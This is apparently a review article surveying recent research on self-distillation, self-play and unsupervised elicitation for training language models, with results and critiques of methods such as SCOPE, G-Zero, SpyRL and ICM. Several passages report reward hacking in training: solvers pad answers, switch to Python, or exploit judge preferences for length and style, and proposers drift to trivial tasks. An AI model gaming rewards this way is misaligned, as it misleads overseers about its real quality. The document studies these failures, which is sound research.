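In a stranger test, Zhang and colleagues set the temperature so high that about 62% of the training examples contained no usable code, and many turned into gibberish. The score still rose to 48.1%, so correct programs can't account for most of the gain, and the model must already have had much of the ability. Users couldn't have got the same gain by adjusting the temperature, because the original model scored between 41.3% and 43.5% at every temperature the researchers tried. In Karan and Du's experiment, by contrast, a lower temperature produced most of the gain on competition mathematics.

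The three models that already reasoned at length before answering gained only 2 to 5 points. RL might already have brought out most of their ability, but they also all started with higher scores than any of the other models and trained for 300 steps instead of 2,500. The training left the 30-billion-parameter models' performance outside competitive programming roughly unchanged.

*GATES* (Stein, Huang and Goldstein, 2026) combines privileged context with a vote. The teacher answers a mathematics question eight times with access to a relevant document. If at least four answers agree, the student trains on the full reasoning behind those answers. Otherwise the program skips the question. On 50 questions kept out of training, the student's accuracy without the document rose from 46.0% to 62.0%.

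The document clearly helped the tutor, which answered 70.1% of the training questions correctly while the student answered 35.8%. But each question came from its own document, so facts from the training documents are unlikely to explain much of the gain on the other 50 questions. The student more likely learned better ways of reasoning, and it also learned to end with an answer the marking program could read.

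Without the agreement filter, accuracy reached 54.0%, a difference of four questions out of 50, which could easily be chance. On public mathematics tests, the average score rose from 20.2% to 35.4% with the filter and to 31.1% without it, which is better evidence that filtering helped. The run without the filter still used partly filtered data, because Stein and colleagues had already dropped questions on which fewer than five of eight tutor answers agreed. They marked answers to the 50 questions against the consensus of a larger model, which had also written the questions, so the held-out score partly measures agreement with that model.

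Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, get their improvement from filtering alone. The model writes eight solutions to each question without being given the answers, then checks them in three ways. It guesses the question from the solution and compares the guess with the original question, looks for errors of fact and logic, and judges whether the solution is correct. It runs each check five times, and only solutions that pass every time enter the training data.

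This raised Qwen3-4B's score on AIME 2026 from 59.3% to 69.3%. The average gain over two tests in each subject was 8.4 points in mathematics, 5.6 in science and 4.2 in programming. The paper's abstract gives figures about twice as large because it adds the gains on the two tests together. With a single prompt to check whether the solution was correct, the gain in mathematics was only 4.9 points.

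A filter of this kind can do something that a vote cannot. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the model's solutions are right, and the checks pass right solutions at rate $a$ and wrong ones at rate $b$. Among the solutions that pass, the odds of being right are

$$\frac{a}{b} \times \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If a model is right 40% of the time and its checks pass 60% of right solutions but only 20% of wrong ones, two-thirds of the solutions that pass and become training data will be right. Training the same model on its majority-vote answers would have made it worse. Filtering this way improves the data whenever right solutions pass more often than wrong ones, and adds nothing if they pass equally often.

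Lee and Liang also ran the same checks on each test problem without training the model. Using up to 168 calls per problem, the untrained 4-billion-weight model scored 68.0% on AIME 2026. The trained model scored slightly higher with one call, because distillation had put the benefit of the checks into its weights.

However, when they trained the model on unfiltered programs, it became worse at programming. This seems to contradict Apple's result, but the difference is probably that Apple changed how the model sampled. Unless researchers change the sampling distribution, filter the answers or add context, a model can learn nothing from its own answers except its mistakes.

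### When a better-informed teacher makes a worse student

Privileged context can also hurt performance. Kim and colleagues applied self-distillation to a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, with a teacher that could see the full solution to each mathematics problem. The model's performance on AIME 2024, whose problems were not in the training set, fell by about 40%. Ordinary RL on the same training problems raised it slightly.

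They blame the loss of expressed doubt. On 100 difficult problems, the unaided model wrote about 13,000 tokens per answer and used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" 182 times. Given the full solution, it wrote under 2,000 tokens and used such words nine times. A model that has the solution doesn't need to express doubt, but its student learns the same confident style without having the solution.

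To test the effect of this style alone, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of the model on 800 correct solutions each. The first copy trained on solutions the model wrote unaided, and the second on solutions it wrote while it could see the answers. The first copy's score on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8% to 51.0%, and the second copy's fell to 20.2%. Because all the solutions were correct, filtering for correctness would not have prevented these drops.

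In another test, they ran ordinary RL but penalised words that express doubt. Scores fell, though less than with self-distillation. This supports their explanation, but penalising the word "check" may also stop a model from checking its work, so the test doesn't fully separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the reasoning behind it.

In earlier work on chemistry, self-distillation made answers shorter and more accurate. But the chemistry questions came in only six types, and the same types appeared in training and testing. The mathematics models were trained on about 14,000 different problems and tested on others. When Kim and colleagues varied the number of training problems, models trained by self-distillation quickly learned sets of up to 128 but fell behind those trained with RL at 512. Doubt seems to be useful on unfamiliar questions but mostly wasted effort on familiar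 ones.

Repeating the loop made the problem worse. If the teacher's weights changed along with the student's, the student's new confidence made the next teacher more confident still. Changing the teacher's context doesn't always help either. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) varied that context across several models, and OLMo-3-7B-Think got worse under every condition.

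Research is full of unfamiliar problems, so the same thing could happen there. One could show a teacher model the result of an experiment and have it explain, as if it didn't know the result, why the experiment was worth running. A student trained on these explanations might learn to sound confident about experiments without getting better at choosing them.

### How far the loop could go on open-ended work

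The experiments with reported gains all used tasks with answers that someone could mark, such as mathematics, programming, science questions and tool choice, rather than open-ended tasks. GATES also needs a final answer that a program can extract and compare, which a research proposal doesn't have.

The method in *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) comes closer. Its training tasks involve long documents, and the teacher model receives written feedback on particular criteria from an earlier attempt. This feedback is the only reward. The method could work for essays or research plans, but the feedback comes from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the student may be learning that model's judgement instead of using more of its own.

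In 2026 one observer asked whether language models reason too poorly for repeated amplification to improve them much, even after training on almost everything people have written. That would explain why AI companies rely on RL with checkable answers. The problem might be in the models, in human reasoning, or in reasoning itself. If it is in human reasoning, even a person who could consult unlimited copies of themselves would get stuck.

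One reply was that models do have a fixable weakness, but that reasoning can't replace missing evidence. Running an experiment is often much easier than working out the result by thought, and no amount of thought will predict the weather far ahead from limited measurements. The same is true of much research judgement, since whether an idea will work often depends on facts that nobody knows yet.

In the same reply, the participant pointed out that RL already contains a form of amplification, because a model takes a long time to work something out and then learns to do it faster. Another participant agreed, but argued that the model first needs a sense of which lines of thought are promising. The internet has enough checkable mathematics and code to teach this up to human level and somewhat beyond, but perhaps no further. A third disputed that models have read nearly everything, since one estimate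 puts the world's high-quality web text at up to 160 trillion tokens, about eleven times the training data of DeepSeek-V3-Base.

OpenAI's October 2026 results make it hard to argue that models reason poorly about mathematics. For other work, a rough calculation shows how much the reliability of small steps matters. If a question breaks down into 20 parts and the model gets each right 90% of the time, it gets all of them right only 12% of the time. Taking the majority of five tries at each part raises this to 84%. But voting doesn't help if the model is usually wrong about a part, or if its five tries share the same mistake. Amplification could therefore greatly improve open-ended work if models' small judgements are mostly right and their errors mostly independent. None of these experiments measured either condition.

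## Self-play: training a model on tasks it sets itself

Most of the distillation experiments needed questions that someone else had written. In self-play, the model can write the questions too. A proposer sets tasks, a solver attempts them, and a verifier scores the attempts. Some papers call the proposer a challenger and the verifier a judge. The proposer and the solver usually start as copies of one model. The verifier can be a program that runs code, a reward model, or another copy of the model.

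Unlike chess, open-ended tasks have no rules that decide who won. If self-play still improved a model at these tasks, without human answers or a stronger model to learn from, much of the gain would probably come from ability the model already had.

### One round of training

A typical round goes like this:

1. The proposer writes a batch of tasks, and a filter discards any that are malformed or impossible to score.
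2. The solver attempts each task several times.
3. The verifier scores the attempts, which gives an estimate of how often the solver succeeds.
4. RL makes the proposer more likely to write tasks of a useful difficulty.
5. The updated proposer writes new tasks, the solver attempts them, and RL makes the solver's higher-scoring attempts more likely.
6. The next round starts with the improved solver. Some of the old tasks are now too easy, so the proposer has to find harder ones.

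*Explorer-Zero* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, follows this pattern. The solver stays fixed while the proposer learns, and it makes eight attempts at each proposed task. Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of the solver's success rate. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error is about 18 percentage points.

### Why proposers aim for tasks the solver gets half right

The kind of RL that DeepSeek used learns nothing from a task if every attempt earns the same reward. Suppose a solver succeeds with probability $p$, earning 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The variance of its reward is

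$$p(1-p),$$

which is largest at $p = 1/2$. The chance that eight attempts all earn the same reward is $p^8 + (1-p)^8$.

| Success rate | Variance | Chance that all eight attempts score the same |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 20% or 80% | 0.16 | 17% |
| 5% or 95% | 0.05 | 66% |

Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, therefore pay the proposer most when the solver's average score $\bar g$ is one half:

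$$f(\bar g) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|\bar g - 1/2|}{1/2}\right)$$

A task with an average score of 60% earns the proposer 0.8, and one with an average of 90% earns 0.2.

They also note that DeepSeek's formula divides by the standard deviation, so any group of eight attempts with mixed results carries the same total weight, whether one attempt succeeded or four did. Very hard and very easy tasks are wasteful because in most groups the attempts all fail or all succeed. When scores can take values between 0 and 1, they also differ so little on such tasks that dividing by the standard deviation mostly magnifies noise.

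A success rate of one half doesn't guarantee that a task is worth learning from. A solver asked to guess the result of a hidden coin flip would be right half the time no matter how long it trained.

### Absolute Zero: tasks that a computer can check

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model both propose and solve programming puzzles, and Python checked the solutions. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and an output, with one of the three missing. For a program that adds up the squares of a number's digits, the solver might have to work out that 34 gives 25, find an input that gives 25, or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs. The proposer doesn't have to work out the answer, because Python can compute it.

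If $\bar r$ is the solver's success rate, the proposer's reward is $1 - \bar r$, or 0 if $\bar r$ is exactly 0 or 1. The reward is highest for the hardest tasks that the solver sometimes gets right, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, the reward would be 0.875 for a task solved once and 0.5 for a task solved four times.

Versions of Qwen's coding model with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. On coding and mathematics together, the method beat earlier models trained by RL on human-written tasks by an average of 1.8 points. Two 7-billion-weight models trained by self-play only on code gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics, while models trained by RL on human-written coding tasks gained 0.65 on average.

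The models can't have learned much algebra or geometry from puzzles about short programs, so they must already have had most of the mathematical knowledge. But their scores before training may have understated that knowledge simply because of poor formatting. They were base models, and the training penalised badly formatted answers, which alone can raise a base model's score.

### Why the loop stalls

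Self-play on code can also go wrong. Zhao and colleagues found that their proposer tended towards trivial programs such as $f(x) = x$. The proposer scores zero for a puzzle that the solver always gets right but loses a point for a malformed one, so trivial puzzles may have been a safe choice. With R-Zero, which uses the solver's own majority vote as the verifier, performance improves at first and then declines, as it did in other majority-vote training.

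Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, argue that loops stall when the proposer keeps producing tasks but the tasks contain nothing more for the solver to learn. To define this, they look for the model $P$ that gives the shortest total description of the training data $X$, among models with a limited size and a limited amount of computation:

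$$P^* = \arg\min_{P} \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

Here $|P|$ is the length of the model's description, and the second term is the surprise that remains after the model's predictions. The learnable information is $|P^*|$. A million copies of one digit and a million coin flips both need only a tiny model, but the copies leave no surprise, while the flips leave a great deal because they have no pattern. Useful tasks have a lot of structure that the solver can find with the computation it has.

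In practice, they train a model on the data and add up how much more surprising each token was when the model first saw it than after training. This is close to the excess description length that Donoway and colleagues use to distinguish training that reveals an ability from training that teaches it.

They applied the measure to the same three kinds of programming puzzle. Stronger proposers wrote puzzles with more learnable information, and puzzles that asked for a program had much more than the other two kinds. But over repeated rounds of self-play, the amount fluctuated instead of growing. The solver got worse, and the proposer came to rely on a few patterns.

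Liu and colleagues recommend three changes:

- The solver's improvements should feed back into the proposer and the verifier. It is often easier to set or check a task than to solve it, which is how a weak proposer can train a stronger solver, but the advantage runs out if only the solver improves.
- The model should grow, or get more time to think, as the tasks become richer.
- The proposer should look for outside information, such as documents, that suits what the solver is ready to learn.

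An experiment by Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, supports the third recommendation. They had models write 1,000 requests each and estimated how many distinct kinds there were. Without examples to work from, even a very capable model seems to repeat much the same requests. The most varied model, DeepSeek-V4, produced the equivalent of 12 kinds. Drawing on a pool of 175 existing tasks raised the best result to 29.

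Liu and colleagues ran small experiments. They diagnose the problem but do not test a loop that has all three remedies, and they concede that the first remedy currently works only where answers are easy to check.

### A learned score in place of a checker

Kuba, Gu and colleagues at Meta tried self-play on general requests in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (September 2025). They used a single model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, as both proposer and solver, and an existing reward model to score the answers. Training rewarded the solver for raising the score and the proposer for lowering it.

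With GPT-4o as the judge, the trained model won 40.6% of comparisons with the original on AlpacaEval. The break-even point is one third, because the original model wins, ties and loses equally often when compared with itself. Ordinary RL on human-written requests did about as well, at 40.9%. When Kuba and colleagues trained that second model further with self-play, its win rate rose to 43.1%. The model improved greatly on one set of conversational requests but got worse on another set typical of chatbot users.

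Rewarding the proposer only for low solver scores pushed it towards impossible tasks, from which a solver may learn little. After 500 steps, one task was to explain how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, one was to give instructions for building a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using one scuba tank, and after 1,500, one was to create a new programming language in under 1,000 characters.

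The solver also learned shortcuts. With a different reward model, it began answering most requests in Python, whether or not they asked for code. Its scores from that reward model rose, but its performance on AlpacaEval did not. Kuba and colleagues made self-play more stable by having the original model also rate each exchange for clarity and usefulness. They acknowledge that the reward model still limits how good the solver can get.

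### SCOPE: criteria taken from a document

SCOPE gives the verifier information that the solver lacks. The proposer reads a Wikipedia article and writes a task, either a question or a request for a summary, a plan or a piece of writing. The verifier, a frozen copy of the original model, uses the article to write a list of yes-or-no criteria. The solver gets only the task and has to search Wikipedia for what it needs. Its main reward is the share of criteria that its answer meets, with small bonuses for using the right format and for searching.

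Kwan and colleagues tested three models on eight sets of open-ended tasks, including research questions, health advice and creative writing. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini graded the answers. For comparison, they trained each model by RL on about 9,000 prompts that people had collected, with criteria written by stronger models.

| Model | Before training | After SCOPE | After RL on collected prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
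| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 38.5 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 43.1 | 41.5 |

Some of the early gain came from the models learning how to use the search tool. Qwen3-8B had learned this by the end of the first round, but its score still rose from 39.7 to 43.1 over the next two. To find out what had improved, Kwan and colleagues had the third-round model write from the first-round model's searches, and vice versa. On scholarly questions, better writing from the same evidence added 3.5 points and better searching added 2.2.

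The solver improved much more when the proposer kept learning too. With the proposer frozen after the first round, the solver gained only 0.8 points over the next two rounds, instead of 3.4. When both kept learning, Qwen3-8B reached a score of 44.8 after six rounds, but the sixth round added only 0.4 points.

When either of two safeguards was missing, training left the model with a lower average score than the 37.7 it had before training. When nothing checked that tasks related to the article, the proposer drifted towards vague tasks on which the solver reliably earned middling scores, and the average fell to 37.4. When nothing discouraged long answers, the solver padded them because the verifier gave longer answers higher scores, and the average fell to 32.8. GPT-5.4-mini gave these models lower scores even though they earned high rewards in training, so it didn't share all of the verifier's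 weaknesses.

SCOPE works without a program to check answers, but it still relies on the article for facts to check them against. Good criteria name specific dates, sums of money and people. When a smaller model with 4 billion weights wrote the criteria, it often left such facts out, and the solver's average fell by 2.8 points. Changing the size of the model that applied the criteria made a difference of at most 0.7 points. For a question such as which experiment to run next, there may be no article to take the criteria from.

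### G-Zero: how much a hint changes the answer

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, do without a verifier altogether. The proposer writes a question $q$ and a hint $h$. The solver first writes an answer $a$ of $T$ tokens without the hint, and the program then measures how much less likely that same answer becomes once the solver can see the hint:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})\Big]$$

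If each token had a probability of 50% without the hint and 40% with it, $\delta$ would be about 0.22. The proposer's reward increases with $\delta$, with penalties for long hints and repeated questions. The reward should therefore be highest for questions that the solver answers badly and hints that contain something it had missed.

The solver then writes a second answer after seeing the hint, and training makes it favour that answer over the unaided one. This is self-distillation with privileged context that the model generates itself. Huang and colleagues keep only the half of the pairs with the smallest $\delta$, partly because a very large $\delta$ can mean that the hint gave the answer away. In the pairs they kept, $\delta$ averaged 0.04 to 0.06 depending on the subject, so the hint made a typical token of the unaided answer only about 4% to 6% less likely.

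The weakness is that $\delta$ measures how much a hint changes the answer, not whether the answer improves. A hint to answer in the style of a pirate would make the original answer very unlikely without making the new one better. Huang and colleagues prove that the method approaches the best possible solver under idealised conditions. One of these conditions is that hinted answers are nearly always better, which a verifier would normally establish.

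They tested two models with 8 billion weights on conversation, following instructions and competition mathematics. After two rounds, the average over seven scores rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.77 to 43.90 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. R-Zero lowered both averages. A program could mark the answers for everything except conversation, where the much larger Qwen3-235B compared each answer with GPT-4 Turbo's. Llama's win rate in conversation rose from 24.1% to 27.9%, while Qwen3-8B-Base's fell from 8.9% to 8.5%.

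These gains are small. Huang and colleagues say the solver absorbs "structural and stylistic patterns" from the hinted answers, such as breaking a problem into parts. Those patterns can be useful, but learning them falls far short of developing better judgement about what to write.

### SpyRL: a writing task with a hidden spy

*From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) turns writing into a game whose outcome a simple rule can decide. The method, SpyRL, gives five copies of a model the same task, such as summarising a government report, but one copy, the spy, gets a version with 20% of the text missing. All five write their answers, then read one another's and vote on which copy was the spy. The program has a record of which copy was the spy, so it can score the votes exactly.

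Voters earn a reward for naming the spy. Writers earn more when they attract less suspicion. If the spy gets $m_s$ votes, player $j$ among the $n$ others gets $m_j$, and those others average $\bar m$, the rewards for writing are

$$r_s = -\beta(m_s - \bar m), \qquad r_j = \frac{\beta}{n}(m_s - \bar m) - \lambda(m_j - \bar m),$$

where $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set the strength of the two effects. Suppose both are 1, the spy gets three votes and one innocent player gets two. The spy's reward is −2.5, the suspected player's is about −0.9, and each of the other three earns about 1.1. The rewards always add up to zero.

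Because the spy is at a disadvantage, the program also compares each player's result with the usual result for its role. When Wang and colleagues left out this correction in the mathematics version of the game, Qwen3-4B performed worse than before training.

With GPT-4o as the judge, the trained Qwen3-8B beat the original in 75.4% of comparisons on summaries and 77.3% on creative writing. It also beat versions trained with R-Zero and Absolute Zero by similar margins. Wang and colleagues showed GPT-4o each pair in both orders, so a preference for whichever answer came first can't explain the result.

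The SpyRL experiments also used human judges, which the SCOPE and G-Zero experiments did not. Ten PhD students ranked anonymous answers to 400 writing prompts. Qwen3-4B trained with SpyRL beat the original model in 80% of comparisons on one set of prompts and 85% on the other, and beat the version trained with Absolute Zero in 74% and 72%. Each student read a different 40 prompts, so each prompt's ranking is one person's opinion, but the combined result is hard to dismiss. Win rates measure how often readers preferred an answer, not by how much, so a small but consistent improvement could produce a high win rate.

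Wang and colleagues also trained a model on scores that GPT-4o gave according to written criteria. SpyRL nearly matched this model, winning 48% to 49% of comparisons overall, and avoided the cost of GPT-4o's scoring, which was about $900.

It is less clear why the game improves writing. The reward should teach a player to use all the information it has, so one might expect its stories to follow the prompt more consistently. The students saw some improvement in consistency, but more in novelty and emotion. Wang and colleagues report that in 100 games, the players with the most votes had written the answers that GPT-4o ranked lowest. This is partly a result of the game's design, because the spy has less information and so tends to write worse and attract votes. Comparing only the innocent players would better show whether the votes track quality.

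### Training the judge too

A frozen verifier can stop being useful once the solver has learned every distinction the verifier can make. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the judge along with the proposer and solver. The judge learns from pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the models produced it. The solver's answer should beat the proposer's, since only the solver has practised answering. An answer the models assemble from solutions to smaller questions should beat one the solver writes in a single attempt. The second kind of pair applies Christiano's iterated amplification.

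With Qwen3 base models of 4 and 8 billion weights, J-Zero beat its baselines, R-Zero and G-Zero, by an average of 8.0 points on three sets of open-ended tasks. It kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the baselines got worse after two. *Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher* (2026) also trains all three roles, for research tasks with web access.

J-Zero's judge started as an existing reward model with 8 billion weights, already trained on preference data. The assumption about assembled answers may also fail on tasks that don't divide neatly. For example, someone can plan ten good parts of a research project that together answer no interesting question.

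### How far the gains point to hidden ability

Self-play can still bring in new information. Absolute Zero learns from the results of running Python code, and SCOPE learns from Wikipedia. SpyRL uses existing reports and story prompts, but no model answers. G-Zero comes closest to using no outside information, so it is the cleanest test of what a model can draw out of itself. It gained only 1.1 to 1.5 points. The gain may be small because G-Zero's training signal is a poor guide to quality, so it doesn't put a limit on how much hidden ability a model has. But it is little evidence that the amount is large.

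The models are also far smaller than commercial ones. Apart from Absolute Zero's largest model, none of the solvers had more than 8 billion weights, and Kwan and colleagues leave open whether SCOPE's gains would hold at larger sizes. Absolute Zero compared base models of different sizes and found that bigger models gained more. But in SCOPE, which compared post-trained models of similar size, the strongest model gained least. Today's leading models have had much more post-training than either group, so SCOPE may be the better guide to them, but three models are too few to tell.

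Another reason for caution is that style can mislead model graders. Yu and colleagues chose 150 pairs of answers in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead a judge. Without written criteria, nine models picked the better answer 36% to 54% of the time on average, which is roughly chance or worse. With criteria, they did so 64% to 84% of the time. Graders do better on ordinary cases, but self-play can make the tricky ones more common, because it rewards the solver for whatever the judge scores highly. This is less of a problem for SpyRL's stories, since style is much of what makes a story good, than for research proposals, which can be well written and still not be worth carrying out.

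Better scores on tasks that a model didn't practise are harder to attribute to the judge's preferences. After training with SCOPE on only open-ended tasks, the three models gained 7.8 to 13.8 points on short factual questions. GPT-5-mini graded these answers too, but style can affect the grade of a short answer much less. The questions still required searching, which the models had practised.

G-Zero raised Qwen's average on competition mathematics from 8.8 to 11.8, although less than a tenth of its training data was mathematics. The first 100 training pairs produced about 40% of that gain. Because the model improved so quickly, the training seems more likely to have revealed an ability it already had than to have taught it a new one.

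Other evidence suggests that transfer is limited. Writing was one of the four kinds of task in SCOPE's training, although Kwan and colleagues say that its gains carry over to creative writing. Without writing tasks in training, Qwen3-8B scored 20.3 on creative writing, compared with 28.4 after the full training and 24.9 before any. In SpyRL, training on either summaries or stories improved the other, though less than direct training did. Training on mathematics made both worse, and the resulting model won only 41% of writing comparisons with the original.

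Of SCOPE's eight tests, the closest to research judgement grades research plans against criteria taken from published papers. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 53.9 to 57.7, but only to 54.8 when it included no planning tasks. DR Tulu, which has the same base model but learned from the outputs and grades of stronger OpenAI models, scored 68.4. If that score reflects better planning, SCOPE achieved only about a quarter of the improvement possible for a model of this size. DR Tulu may instead have learned new skills from the stronger models, or how to write plans that a model grader scores highly. Criteria from a finished paper also can't test how well a model chooses a topic, because the topic is already set.

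## Drawing out a model's judgement without human labels

Self-play and distillation both need a way to tell good answers from bad ones, which developers lack for open-ended tasks. The model itself might provide one. Its training data includes many reviews, corrections and arguments, so it may have learned to judge quality well enough to be useful, even if it judges poorly when simply asked.

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tried to draw out a model's judgement with Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). A developer writes a list of unlabelled claims, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". ICM searches for the set of true-or-false labels that fit together best according to a base model, then fine-tunes the model on those labels.

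### Scoring a set of labels

The main part of the score is mutual predictability. For each claim, the program shows the model all the other claims with their labels and measures the probability that the model gives to this claim's label. It then adds up the logarithms:

$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_{i} \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a claim, $y_i$ is its label, and $D$ is the whole labelled set. The sum is high when the labels follow a single rule that the model can pick up from the examples.

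Calling every claim true also follows a single rule. ICM therefore subtracts $\mathcal{I}(D)$, a count of contradictions between labels:

$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

The contradictions are simple. Two different answers to a mathematics problem can't both be right, and A and B can't each be better than the other. Wen and colleagues start with $\alpha = 50$ and sometimes lower it to speed up the search.

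They illustrate the idea with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 must have opposite labels, and so must claims 3 and 4. The table adds invented probabilities to show how the score works. For simplicity, each label in a row has the same probability given the other three.

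| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label | $\mathcal{P}$ | $\mathcal{I}$ | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.20 | −6.44 | 0 | −322 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14 |

The sensible set does much better than the other two consistent sets. The third row does badly because it labels both honesty and hacking tests as good, and no simple rule connects the two. The second row follows a rule, but it treats "harmless" as if it meant "harmful", so it does worse only because the model knows what the word means.

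The all-true row has the best score, even though it contains two contradictions (the formula counts each one twice). With $\alpha$ this large, the penalty is too small to rule it out. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so their program also repairs them directly.

### Searching for the labels

With 2,000 claims there are $2^{2000}$ possible sets of labels, far too many to try. ICM builds up one set step by step:

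1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight, and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks another claim, favouring unlabelled ones with a logical link to claims it has already labelled. It can also return to an old claim, which lets it correct early mistakes.
3. It gives the claim whichever label the model finds more probable in light of the others.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries each consistent way of labelling the two claims and keeps the one with the best score.
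5. It keeps the change if $U$ rises. If $U$ changes by a negative amount $\Delta$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$.

The temperature $T$ starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the start and about a 2% chance after 1,000 steps. Accepting some bad changes early keeps the search from settling on the first passable set of labels it finds. In tests with 128 claims, the search needed two to four steps per claim.

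The program then fine-tunes the base model on the finished labels, as if people had written them. Even when Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, final accuracy on one task fell only moderately.

### How it compared with human labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four kinds of judgement: whether a solution to a school mathematics problem is correct, whether an answer repeats a common misconception, which of two chatbot replies is more helpful and harmless, and which of two blog posts a man wrote. They used Llama 3.1 base models with 8 or 70 billion weights and compared three sources of training labels.

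| Task | Benchmark or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics solutions | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Misconceptions | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Chatbot replies | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Blog authors | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The labels in the first column are the benchmark's correct answers, except for chatbot replies, where each label is one person's opinion of a pair. The test for chatbot replies used the majority view of four people. A model is trained on text by many people, so its own labels may be closer to a majority view than one annotator's labels are, which could explain why ICM did better on chatbot replies.

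The blog task shows that the method isn't limited to what people can judge. Five human annotators were right about 60% of the time on a sample of 100 pairs, while the ICM model came close to 80%.

Wen and colleagues also found that models did considerably better when given ICM's labels as examples than when given equally accurate labels with mistakes placed at random. ICM's mistakes presumably follow the model's own understanding of the task. This helps when that understanding is nearly right, but it also means that ICM will repeat any consistent error in it.

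ICM did no better than chance on another task, which was designed to defeat it. The correct answer was whichever of two poems mentioned the sun, but the model was told only to judge which poem was better. Nothing the model has read connects the sun with quality, so the preference was not salient, meaning that the model would not readily draw that distinction itself. The method can find judgements the model already makes, but not what a particular person wants.

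### An assistant trained without human preferences

In a harder test, Wen and colleagues used ICM to train a reward model based on Claude 3 Haiku, then used RL to train an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, their June 2025 summary, reports that both did better than versions trained with human labels.

A later version of the paper repeats the experiment with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. The examples were too long to fit in one prompt, so the researchers divided the data into parts, fine-tuned a model on all but one part, and used it to relabel the remaining part. They labelled 5,000 pairs of replies this way and trained a reward model on them. They trained a second reward model on production-quality human labels, then used each reward model to train an assistant.

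The two assistants did equally well on average. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. The scores came from Anthropic's reward model for Claude 4 Opus, not from human raters.

ICM looks weaker when the reward models are compared directly. With 5,000 unlabelled pairs, it beat training on 512 human labels by 6% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 15% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. But when Sonnet was trained on 5,000 human labels, it did better on average than the ICM version, and it scored 66% on two difficult tests where most of the reward models were close to chance. The human labels taught Sonnet something that ICM had not drawn out. Wen and colleagues expect unsupervised methods to regain the advantage once models know more than people about the tasks, but this experiment doesn't test that.

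### Simpler methods did nearly as well

Some of ICM's success comes from much simpler causes. In *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues measured, on the same tasks, how much of the gap between plain prompting and correct labels each part of the method closes. If plain prompting scores 50% and correct labels give 70%, a method that scores 66% closes 80% of the gap.

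Putting a couple of examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the gap. Random labels carry no information about which claims are true, so they must help by showing the model the kind of question and how to answer it. For chatbot replies, a single example with a random label did about as well as several with correct ones.

Most of the remaining improvement came from bootstrapping, in which the model labels some claims, uses those labels as examples in its next prompt, and then labels more claims. Together with a rule against contradictions, this closed 83% to 100% of the gap with prompting and 91% to 99% with fine-tuning. Bootstrapping never calculates mutual predictability, although choosing each label in light of earlier ones probably increases it. In the forum discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a participant who had mentored follow-up work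 now doubts that mutual predictability explains ICM's success.

Shrivastava and colleagues also found problems with the original results:

- The rule against contradictions on the misconceptions task came from the correct answers. Asked for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, the benchmark includes London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg as answers, and the rule says that all four have the same label. A model that knows one of them is wrong can then work out the rest. This could have inflated the 90.9%.
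- A stray space at the end of each prompt made the base models look worse than they were. With their own prompts, the base model scored about 75% on blog authors without any examples, instead of the 65% or so that Wen and colleagues reported. That leaves only a few points for ICM to add.
- They couldn't reproduce ICM with the published code and settings. On chatbot replies, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the program had labelled 256 claims. Without correct answers to compare against, a developer wouldn't know when to stop.

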